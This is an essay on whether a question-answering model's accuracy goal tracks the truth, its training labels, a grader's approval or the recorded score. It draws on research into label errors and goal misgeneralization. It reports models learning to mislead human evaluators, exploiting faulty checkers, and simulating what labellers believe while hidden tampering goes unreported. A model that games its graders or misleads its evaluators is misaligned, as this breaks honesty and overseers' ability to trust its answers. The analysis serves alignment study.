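# What a question-answering model's accuracy goal would be about: the truth, the labels, the grader's approval or the recorded score

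## Four things an accuracy goal could be about

An answerer is a language model that developers have trained to answer questions. They start with a model that has already learned to predict text from a huge collection of it, then change it step by step to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The resulting model is usually accurate, and people naturally describe it as trying to be accurate. Accuracy is agreement with something, which in training could be any of four things: the truth; the label, which is the answer stored in the training data as correct; the verdict of the grader, which is the person, program or model that judges the answer; or the recorded score, which is the number a computer stores for the answer. On most questions, an answer that agrees with one of these agrees with all four, so a model gives the same answers whichever one it aims at. When the four differ,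 it matters which one is the target, meaning the one the model's goal is about.

### One question on its way through training

Suppose the parents of a six-month-old girl with mild eczema and a family history of allergies ask whether to keep peanut out of her diet until she is three. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics would have said yes, because it advised holding peanut back until that age for infants at risk of food allergy, as *What is causing the rise in food allergy?* recounts. Such advice rested for years on expert opinion alone, according to *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy*. *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines* (Gupta, Bilaver and colleagues, 2020) describes how the advice changed. In 2008 the academy reported a lack of convincing evidence for the delay. In 2015 a randomised trial found that high-risk infants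 who started on peanut between four and eleven months had 81% less peanut allergy by age five. Guidelines in 2017 reversed the old advice and said that infants with mild to moderate eczema should start at around six months.

Suppose a developer takes training questions from a 2005 textbook (an invented one, though the medicine is real). The label for this question is "yes, keep peanut out". During training, the model answers "no, start now". A grader judges the answer, and a program turns the judgement into a number, say 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The training algorithm then uses a number, called the reward, to make such answers more or less likely in future.

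The truth here is a fact about infants and peanuts. It was presumably the same in 2000, although the trial later changed what doctors had reason to believe. The label is a fact about a file. The verdict is an event that happens after the grader sees the answer. The recorded score is also a fact about a file, which software writes during training. The label can be false, the verdict can differ from the label, and the recorded score can differ from the verdict. Any one of these mismatches can occur without the others.

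In the 2005 textbook example, the label is wrong, but the grader and the program both work correctly. When the model gives the true answer, the grader finds that it doesn't match the label, and the program stores a 0.

Medicine has many questions whose labels may no longer match the truth. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found 1,535 questions that had been examined more than once in Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. The conclusion had changed for 512 of them, a third. A changed conclusion doesn't always make the old label false. Reviewers found too little evidence in 2011 to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, and found some support for the treatment in 2019. Both conclusions may have been right about the evidence available at the time.

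Answer keys for exams have similar problems. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) examined 107 medical questions, out of 3,076, that all twelve language models they compared got wrong. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models gave the same answer, which differed from the one in the key. A newer model then audited the keys and, after a second review, upheld objections to 65. It judged 18 keys wrong and one outdated, and found the rest of the 65 questions ambiguous or open to an equally good alternative. No clinician has confirmed those counts, and models that learned from the same web pages can share a mistake, so I would treat 18 as a rough figure.

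Clinicians would not necessarily settle which answer is right either. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two clinicians, the second from a pool of nine, answered each of 319 exam questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong. On 97 questions, neither clinician gave the keyed answer. In those cases the key may be wrong, the question may be hard, or clinicians trained in Britain may follow different standards from the American ones behind the exam. Sometimes there is no right answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an audit of a clinical calculation benchmark, found questions that nobody could answer from the information given, where the sensible label would have been "not available".

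The peanut error follows from what doctors believed in 2005, so anyone who knows the textbook's date can predict it. A typing slip is unpredictable because it can land on any question. A wrong label that can be predicted from what the labellers believe or how they work is a systematic label error. Software can also make such errors. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions about hospital records, software had misread "history of" a condition as meaning that the condition was over, and a physician who checked the reference answers found 56.7% of those in that category wrong.

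Suppose next that the developer corrects the label to "no, start now". The verdict can still differ from the label if the grader is a paediatrician who judges from her own knowledge. When Gupta and colleagues surveyed American paediatricians in 2018, they asked about a nearly identical infant, six months old with mild to moderate eczema. Although 93% of the sample knew of the new guidelines, 7% of respondents would have recommended avoiding peanut. (Only about 5% of the doctors invited replied, so the share in the whole profession could be different.) A grader from that 7% would mark the right answer wrong even with the corrected label. But if the label is still the one from 2005, an up-to-date grader who trusts her own judgement will give a verdict closer to the truth than the label is.

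Model graders vary too. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had two models grade the same 1,709 answers about revised clinical guidance. The two disagreed on clinical correctness for 10% of the answers. A grader that relies on a label also inherits the label's errors. In *ClinicalBench*, 63% of the cases where an automatic evaluator marked a right answer wrong were due to faulty reference answers rather than the evaluator's own logic.

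The last link, from verdict to number, can fail badly even though it looks simple. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code change that flipped the sign of the reward. It also flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the model close to ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent while training pushed it towards what the paper calls "maximally bad output". The fault was in the code, not in the human judgements that the reward was meant to represent.

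Developers also loosen this link on purpose. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a model on mathematics, science and puzzles. A checker marked each answer right or wrong, but the training then penalized answers longer than the shortest correct one in the same batch. It also ignored answers that reached the length limit, which made up 15–20% of the total later in that stage. Two answers with the same verdict could therefore receive different rewards.

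The number in the log and the number in the training update are usually copies of each other, but they are separate numbers. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training selects for, points out that someone who altered only the log would change the record without affecting the training.

### Three ways to train an answerer

Which of the four items exist depends on the training method. Three methods are in common use, and *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, distinguishes them largely by what judges the model's output. Supervised fine-tuning imitates examples, preference tuning trains against a learned judge, and the newest method trains against a program.

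**Imitation of labelled answers.** The developer shows the model a question together with its label and adjusts the model so that the label becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, which for one example is

loss = −log p(label | question),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the text of the label. If the model gives the 2005 peanut label a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; raising the probability to 0.8 brings it down to 0.22. The model never composes an answer of its own here, so a grader has nothing to judge. There is a number, but it measures only how far the model's predictions are from the label. Chang and colleagues used nine million examples in this stage, many with responses that other models had written. A label, in other words, need not be anything that a human expert ever thought.

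**Reinforcement learning from ratings.** In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and training makes each one more or less likely depending on its reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the version with human feedback as rewarding outputs that fit human preferences and penalising those that do not. Developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings and grade the millions of answers that no person has time to read. Every answer gets a verdict and a recorded score, but there is usually no label. For example, the paediatrician reads "no, start now" and approves or disapproves without a stored answer to compare it with.

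**Reinforcement learning against an automatic checker.** A program judges the answer, typically by comparing it with a short label or by running the model's code on a set of tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* associates it with tasks that need factual correctness, such as mathematics and programming. In the reasoning stage that Chang and colleagues describe, 83.5% of the questions asked for a final answer in a marked box, which a checker matched against a stored answer with a median length of five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) prefers checkers because the noise in a learned reward model could dominate the training signal. A checker avoids that noise, but when a label is wrong, it still rewards the model for matching it.

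Suppose the model writes sixteen answers to the peanut question and the checker uses the false 2005 label. Twelve answers say "start now" and score 0, and four say "keep peanut out" and score 1, so the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training pushes the model toward or away from each answer by how far its score is above or below the group's average. Each of the four wrong answers therefore gets a push of +0.75, and each of the twelve right ones gets −0.25. If all sixteen answers had been right, they would all have scored 0, equal to the average, and the false label would not have changed the model.

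| Method | Truth | Label | Verdict | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | enters through the label | yes | none | only the loss, a distance from the label |
| Learning from ratings | enters through what the grader knows | usually none | yes | yes |
| Learning against a checker | enters through the label or the tests | usually yes | yes, from a program | yes |

The truth is the same whatever the training method, but it affects training only through whoever wrote the label or through what the grader knows. Puzzles come closest to an exception, because a program can check a solution against the puzzle's rules without a stored answer, so its verdict and the truth are almost the same. Nobody can write such a program for a question about peanuts and infants.

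Most question-answering models have been trained with more than one of these methods. Amazon's model went through eight stages, with imitation first, checkers and model judges in the middle, and ratings of open-ended answers last. So we can't tell from its training method what a model's accuracy goal is about, because models are usually trained in all three ways.

### What an answer can change

The four items also differ in how far the model can affect them, and much of the later disagreement depends on this difference. The truth t(q) and the label ℓ(q) depend only on the question q. The label was in the file before the model began to answer, so the model can match it or miss it but can't change it. The grader gives the verdict v(q, a) after seeing the answer a, so anything in the answer can affect the verdict, including length, tone and confident citations as well as content. The recorded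 score depends on the verdict and on what the software then does with it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on a reward that tracked the correct answer. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than under the imperfect reward. On the question-answering task, this model's explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators tended to choose "unsure". Whether training improved correctness or approval therefore depended on the reward.

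A checker leaves less room for this. Eloquence doesn't affect the result when a program compares five tokens in a box with five tokens in a file, but form still can. The checker that Chang and colleagues used for programming tasks ran only the last marked block of code in a response, so a correct program anywhere else would have received no credit.

### What training rewards and what the model aims at

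A model has a goal, in the behavioural sense, when it tends to choose whatever it expects will bring about some result. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" in this way to predict what a model does, without claiming that the model has feelings or an internal mechanism structured around a goal. Even a tendency to close every bracket in code counts as a goal on this definition. A question-answering model's goal is to match the label if it tends to give the answer it expects to find in the label file. For a question from a 2005 textbook, that answer may be "keep peanut out", even when the model's training data includes the 2015 trial.

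The reward used in training does not settle which goal a model learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent skilfully ran past the obstacles to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. They call the goal that was rewarded the intended objective, and the goal the agent appears to pursue the behavioural objective.

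The agent was correctly rewarded for getting the coin, but in every training level running right earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one behaviour over the other. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to run right because that was easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent whose training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also learned to go for coins elsewhere.

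Two gaps can separate an answerer's goal from the truth. Training may reward something other than the truth, as when the label dates from 2005. And whatever training rewards, the model may come to aim at something that merely coincided with it. Better labels close the first gap but may leave the second open. If every label were true and every verdict sound, an answerer that aimed at the truth and one that aimed at the grader's approval would earn identical scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the difficulty that ordinary test results cannot distinguish a model that pursues the grader's judgement from one that pursues the intended objective, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

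All of this assumes that the answerer has an accuracy goal, and it may not have one. It could have a set of separate habits, such as one for drug doses and another for trick questions, that together happen to score well. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all, and something similar could hold for truth and labels. Langosco and colleagues propose a test based on the model's behaviour in situations unlike its training. They compare how probable that behaviour would be for a policy that pursues some reward function with how probable it would be for a policy that pursues none. If the first probability is larger but the model earns little reward, it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. They were able to compute this comparison for an agent in a simple grid world. For an answerer, the most informative cases would be questions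 on which the truth, the label, the grader's verdict and the recorded score disagree. Those who deny that any single target is fixed expect none of the four to predict the model's answers to such questions.

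## The case that training produces a goal of being right

Developers collect training answers from textbooks, clinical trials, exam keys, paid annotators and the output of programs. These sources differ in date, language, format and care, but they mostly describe the same world. Water boils at a lower temperature high in the mountains, so a physics exam key, a camping guide and a Bolivian cookbook all report this. A model could predict the answers from all these sources by working out what is true and then writing it in the format the question asks for, which leaves much less to learn than the habits of each source separately.

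*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument most explicitly. It argues that truth is the common cause of the labels, because states of the world cause people's beliefs, and beliefs cause what people write. One fact about a chemical compound can therefore explain statements about it in many different contexts. Without that fact, each statement needs a separate explanation.

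The argument also relies on what a model learns before it is trained to answer questions. Predicting a huge collection of text requires a fairly good picture of the world. If the model already has an estimate of what is true, answer training only has to connect that estimate to the output, which is a small change. Simplicity and what remains from pretraining are both part of the implicit prior, meaning everything besides reward that makes training more likely to produce one internal pattern than another. Here, both seem to make a goal about the truth more likely.

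Models sometimes hold more information than their labels. One task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) was to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time. A method that used no human labels searched for the set of answers that best fitted together according to the model's own predictions. It reached 80%, the same as training on correct answers. But the method only works for concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers invented a rule that good poems mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

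A model can have an accurate picture of the world without aiming at the truth. It could use that picture to predict what a labeller would write and give that answer instead, a pattern known as the human simulator. The case that training produces a goal of being right therefore depends on how the labels go wrong.

### Random mistakes

Take a yes-or-no question whose true answer is t. Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the question and of the other labels. Then

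P(label = t) = 1 − e, and P(label ≠ t) = e.

Whenever e is below one half, the first probability is larger, so the likeliest label is the true one. Imitation training then leads to the truth. If the model gives the true answer probability p, its expected loss is

−(1 − e) log p − e log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 1 − e. With 20% of labels wrong, the best the model can do is to give the truth a probability of 0.8, and its top answer is the true one.

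Reinforcement learning against the same labels gives the same result. A model that answers truthfully on a fraction a of the questions matches the label on a fraction

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

Since 1 − 2e is positive, answering truthfully more often raises the average score. No other way of answering scores higher on new questions, because nothing in a question indicates whether its label is wrong.

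*Rate or Fate?* (2026) extends this to graders that accept wrong answers and reject right ones at different rates. J is 1 minus the sum of those two rates, so in the symmetric case above it is 1 − 2e. The theory predicts that wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative, and experiments on programming tasks reproduced the switch at zero.

Some models learn well despite many random grading errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty graders. In one, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and a Qwen model still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning. So the theory describes where training pushes a model, but a particular training run can still fail to get there.

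Pretraining on text seems to have a weaker filter of the same kind. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once with an error. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%, counting every error that the generator could have produced. The derivation above predicts no advantage for the truth when half of the labels are wrong, so it does not account for this small advantage of nine points. Smaller models showed no such preference on the same problems.

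### Mistakes with a pattern

The derivation requires the chance of a wrong label to be below one half on every question, not just on average. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training questions concern food allergy and their labels, taken from the 2005 textbook, are all false, while the other 950 labels are true. The average error rate is only 5%, but on the allergy questions it is 100%. A truthful model matches 950 labels, while a model that gives the medical opinion of 2005 matches all 1,000. A model can learn to give that opinion because these label errors are systematic.

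Krestnikov also tested the case where a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem. The 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution 48.8% of the probability, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the length of the solutions. The preference for truth had disappeared, and it was also absent in models of up to three billion parameters. One exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation, where the correct solution kept 55.6% of the probability.

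These experiments also bear on the premise that training favours compact patterns. Krestnikov first thought that models learned the truth rather than the error because truth compresses better. To test this, he made a false rule more complicated by raising the number of constants it had to store from 1 to 64. The added complexity did not help the correct solution, and he withdrew the claim. In his models, which are far smaller than commercial ones, the outcome depended on whether they could predict the error.

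Predictable errors do more damage in reinforcement learning, because the model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". The share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that a grader's overall error rate predicts such outcomes poorly because it doesn't reflect the pattern of the errors.

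The best reply for someone who thinks the model would aim at truth is to use more varied sources, which helps if the sources err independently. The 2005 textbook is wrong about peanuts, the 2017 guidelines are right, and an old chemistry book has unrelated faults, so truth is still what these sources have most in common. But sources often share their errors. American paediatric textbooks of 2005 presumably agreed about peanuts because their writers had all learned the same advice. Expert belief is therefore also a common cause of the labels, and the truth affects the labels through it. Expert belief predicts the labels at least as well as the truth does, including the false ones. For training to produce a goal of truth anyway, truth has to be simpler for the model to represent than expert belief, or already in place when answer training starts.

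### Rewards that a machine can check

Shared human error matters less when a grader can check an answer without relying on what people believe. Formal proof is the purest case. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. A popular but false belief gets no credit, because no valid proof of it exists. As with puzzles, the verdict and the truth almost coincide, and training no longer rewards the model for matching what people think.

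The formal statement can still differ from the question someone meant to ask. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the kernel certifies that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. If a translator dropped a condition, or wrote "natural numbers" where the problem meant all integers, a valid proof answers a different question. Bugs in the surrounding software can also make a proof look accepted when the kernel has not properly checked it.

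A subtler fault is a statement whose conditions contradict each other, which makes any conclusion provable. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports this fault in a formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. The formal statement had looked faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics, but two of its conditions could not both hold. The project now replaces the conclusion of each theorem with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the conditions are probably contradictory.

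Published human work can also introduce errors. The proof in *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a result in geometry, relied on published theorems that the team had at first stated in Lean without proving. The team had a GPT-6-Astra agent search the code for faults for several hours, and it found two. One was a false published claim that the team had translated correctly, and the other was a formal statement that did not match its source. The team then began proving the borrowed theorems in Lean one by one.

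Everyday checkers are less reliable than Lean. Gupta and Joshi report that programs comparing final answers in mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but reject 7–14% of right ones, for instance because the model wrote 0.5 where the reference answer is 1/2. On general science questions, they reject about half of the right answers. These mistakes mostly teach the model to use a particular notation, which does little harm to the truth of its answers. Tests of computer code tend instead to accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests.

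Even a checker that never accepts a false answer may reward the wrong method. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule produced. One model listed the labels case by case instead on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Better checking removes a reason for the model to learn falsehoods, but it cannot distinguish a model that aims at truth from one that aims at passing the check.

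### Whether models represent truth apart from what people say

The claim that a capable model already tracks the truth is open to a more direct test. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers,

score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations and researchers choose w and b so that true statements score high and false ones low. If a probe fitted on geography also sorts statements about chemistry, the model probably computes something that the two subjects share.

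Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show why predicting text might produce such a thing. False statements cluster. In a set of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would give. A model that notices one falsehood can therefore expect more. In their simplified setting, each text makes two claims, which are both true with probability ρ and otherwise both random. A model that knows the facts and keeps track of whether the first claim was true can lower its loss on the second by

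H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

when there are many possible answers. That is a full bit if half of the texts are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are. Small networks trained on such texts did come to separate true from false. But "true" in this setting means the answer that the training data give most often, so a widespread error would count as true.

Role-play can separate what a model outputs from what it represents internally. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to answer as figures such as Darwin. They then probed it on false claims that the figure would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The model took on the character's identity in 98.4% of test answers,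 yet the score for falsehoods the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. When a user challenged such a claim, the model defended it 14.2% of the time. More thorough character training raised the score by 0.124 and the rate of defence to 62.3%. So a model can learn to output false claims with little change in this internal measure, at least under light training.

The believed falsehoods ended at 0.43, so they were at about 0.38 before any role-play. A probe that picked up only truth should have put them near 0. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may be tracking how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text.

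The evidence is weakest in cases where the true answer differs from the one that would win approval. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, fitted probes on five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, and each probe worked well on the other kinds. They then tested the probes on cases where the model had abandoned its own earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The probes scored about 0.55 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe fitted on all the cases together did well, so the activations do contain a general truth signal. But pushing the activations along that general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while pushing along directions specific to one subject improved them. A model that aimed at truth in general should use its general signal to choose answers, and this experiment suggests that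 the model did not.

Long conversations can reverse the signal. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction in Google's Gemma 3 model and then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness. Basic science facts were still represented as true, but on questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, the answer first represented as false was now represented as true. A science-fiction story in the prompt, clearly framed as a story, had a much weaker effect. The reversal is in tension with the role-play result, possibly because the conversations concerned the model itself or spiritual claims, which the model may represent less stably than textbook physics.

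Researchers also disagree about whether there is a single truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalise well, though it also examines whether every model has a consistent truth direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models and found that common probes gave no reliable direction that carried over to new data. They also found a third signal, for statements that are neither true nor false. Part of the disagreement comes from technique. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted on simple facts got negated sentences exactly backwards in a model's early layers but not in its middle layers. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied 11 models and found that probes detected common misconceptions far better than measures based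 on the model's output. Probes fitted on one dataset were nearly useless on another until the researchers fitted them on several datasets together.

A model may represent the truth without truth being the most prominent feature it represents. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods for getting true answers from a model without reliable labels for the task. On political statements, most of the methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. No method was reliable on such data. If answer training also picks up the most prominent feature, it could miss the truth in the same way.

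In all these tests, researchers mark statements true or false by what informed people now accept, so a probe for expert consensus would pass as easily as a probe for truth. The results support the modest claim that models represent something close to truth, and that this representation can differ from their answers. It is still unknown whether it would have matched the facts about infants or what paediatricians believed in 2000.

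### The Scientist AI Predictor

Bengio and colleagues do not trust ordinary training to reach the truth, because they argue that a model that learns to imitate human text also learns to imitate human mistakes and drives. They propose a different system, the Scientist AI Predictor, whose data separate a claim from the fact that someone made it. Their paper gives requirements and arguments for this design but no working program for marking the data.

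Each record in the Predictor's data is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else is a communication act, which records that a named source said something, with the place and date. *The Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the organisation building the system, contrasts "Newton has an apple" with "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". The peanut label would enter the data as "a 2005 textbook recommended keeping peanut out", which is true. Whether the advice was right becomes a latent variable, which is not stated directly in the data and which the Predictor has to infer.

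Training aims at the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(claim) = P₀(claim | Dₙ),

the probability that the claim should have, given a starting probability P₀ and all n records in the data Dₙ. Take the claim that early peanut prevents allergy, and start it at 0.5. Suppose doctors would have advised avoidance in 2005 with probability 0.9 whether or not the claim was true, since the advice rested on opinion. The textbook then leaves the probability at 0.5, and so would ten more like it. Suppose also that a trial result like the one in 2015 had a probability of 0.8 if the claim was true and 0.02 if it was false. (These numbers are invented.) The posterior becomes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.01), or about 0.98. The false labels have become evidence about doctors, and one good experiment outweighs them.

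To make the Predictor reason this way, the design adds an Explainer, which proposes hidden facts that might account for a record. When a record shows someone asserting a claim, the Explainer must propose the claim's truth as one of those facts. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to the proposed facts and learns from how well they explain the data. Ordinary imitation provides no such training signal on unobserved facts, so any success the Predictor has would not carry over to an ordinary answerer.

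The argument that the Predictor would be accurate needs several assumptions:

- At least one hypothesis available to the Predictor describes the world correctly.
- The data reveal more and more about how the world works, and nobody has chosen them to mislead.
- The training objective reaches its minimum only at the posterior.
- With enough data, the explanations that come out on top include facts about the world, besides facts about who said what.
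- A sentence that asserts a claim comes to mean what it appears to mean, and keeps that meaning across paraphrases, translations and new subjects.
- The Predictor's answers approach the posterior on the questions people actually ask.

The fourth assumption is the common-cause argument again, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as a premise to test by experiment. Their formal argument relies mostly on the last assumption, from which they prove in a few lines that the Predictor will rarely assign high confidence where the posterior does not. The posterior itself can be wrong if the data are sparse or the starting probabilities are poor.

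One objection is that the data treatment must take a position on whether moral or contested claims can be true at all. Bengio and colleagues reply that "this person said torture is wrong" is true or false under any philosophy, so the data treatment doesn't require deciding whether torture is wrong. They accept that the Predictor is not guaranteed to reach moral truth.

Another objection is that outside science and mathematics nearly all the data are communication acts, so the Predictor might never learn to treat a plain statement about, say, history as a question of fact. The reply is that the Explainer makes the Predictor train on such statements. A hidden variable with the wrong meaning would also explain the evidence less compactly, so training should penalise it. Krestnikov found no preference for compact rules, though in a different kind of training, which is a reason to test this experimentally.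 Bengio and colleagues suggest some tests, such as comparing the Predictor's answers to "X" and "someone said X" and checking that the answers stay the same when the statements are translated.

Critics can also point out that exact Bayesian inference requires far too much computation and that data are finite. The paper concedes that its accuracy results hold only as data and computation grow without limit, and it recommends safety margins and abstaining when uncertainty is large. Another worry is that publishing a forecast can change the outcome, as when a price prediction moves a market. The design treats publication as an action whose effects the Predictor can forecast, and a separate rule keeps those effects out of its training.

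The hardest objection is that a model's stated answers may not match what it has worked out internally, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor has to express its hidden variables in ordinary language and use them in its predictions, so an explanation that does not support its conclusion raises the training loss. They admit that this is only a partial solution, because the network could still contain beliefs that none of the Explainer's sentences express.

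## The case that it produces a goal of matching the labels

Much of the case that training produces a goal of matching the labels comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment. In it, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask whether training a model on people's answers would teach it to report what it has worked out or what those people would have concluded. In the second case, the model would be matching their labels.

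### The diamond in the vault

The main example is an AI system that operates the many devices in a vault protecting a diamond. Before the system acts, a predictor forecasts what the vault's camera would show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge from the forecast video whether the diamond would be safe, and the system looks for actions whose video they would approve.

Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or interfere with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The forecast video would then look just like one of a safe diamond. But the predictor could hardly have forecast it correctly without representing the fake or the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers would like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

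To do this, they add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They train it on scenarios that people can understand from the video and the actions, using people's answers as labels. Some of these scenarios include tampering, but only the obvious kind. They hope a reporter trained this way will also answer truthfully about tampering that nobody can see.

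Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. To define them precisely, they suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space.

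The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It looks through the points in space, finds the diamond in the robber's bag, and answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator takes only the forecast video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

| Scenario | In the training set? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
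|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | yes | "safe" | "safe" |
| Obvious theft | yes | "stolen" | "stolen" |
| Hidden theft | no | "stolen" | "safe" |

Both reporters match every label in the training set, so their loss is the same and can't distinguish between them, just as the reward in CoinRun couldn't distinguish between running right and reaching the coin.

After training, a new question has no label for the model to match. A goal of matching the labels would then mean giving the answer that the people who wrote the labels would have given, as the human simulator does in the case of the hidden theft.

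### When labellers make predictable mistakes

The two reporters tie only if the labels are perfect. If the training set includes a few hidden thefts that the labellers marked "safe", the simulator has a lower loss than the translator, just as giving the medical opinion of 2005 matched more labels than giving the truth did. Christiano and colleagues write in an appendix on data errors that, in some sense, learning the translator requires zero systematic error.

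They then soften this, because training can also favour a reporter for reasons other than its answers. Suppose that it minimises

total = loss on the labels + λ × penalty,

where the penalty measures something like the reporter's size or running time, and λ sets how much that counts. Let δ be the extra loss that the translator incurs by being right where the labels are wrong. The translator then has the lower total only if

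λ × (simulator's penalty − translator's penalty) > δ.

Training can tolerate some wrong labels if the translator is simpler than the simulator. If the translator is more complicated, even perfect labels won't help, because δ can't fall below zero. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that if 10,000 examples were enough to teach the translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable.

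They think such accuracy is attainable because developers can leave out questions people are unsure about. One suggestion is to penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. Another is to train a critic model to point out how the person might be wrong. Such a critic might have caught the error in the 2005 peanut label by pointing out that the advice was based only on opinion.

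*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into two theorems. The paper calls an answer honest if the model itself considers it the most probable. An evaluator, human or not, rewards answers that agree with its own best guess. That guess doesn't depend on how the model words its answer, so it works like a label even though the evaluator applies it afterwards. The paper calls a model robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward however the environment changes.

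One theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator, meaning that it answers with whatever the evaluator believes. An honest model gets less reward than it could where the evaluator is predictably wrong. The other theorem is that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable model over another may produce an evaluation simulator.

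Both theorems make strong assumptions. No real model earns the highest possible reward under every change, so the result about learnable mistakes describes a limit that training may approach slowly or never reach. Real training also favors some equally capable models over others, because it has an implicit prior. Someone who thinks truth is the simpler thing to learn can therefore accept the theorem about perfect evaluators and still expect an honest model.

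### Three remedies and their counterexamples

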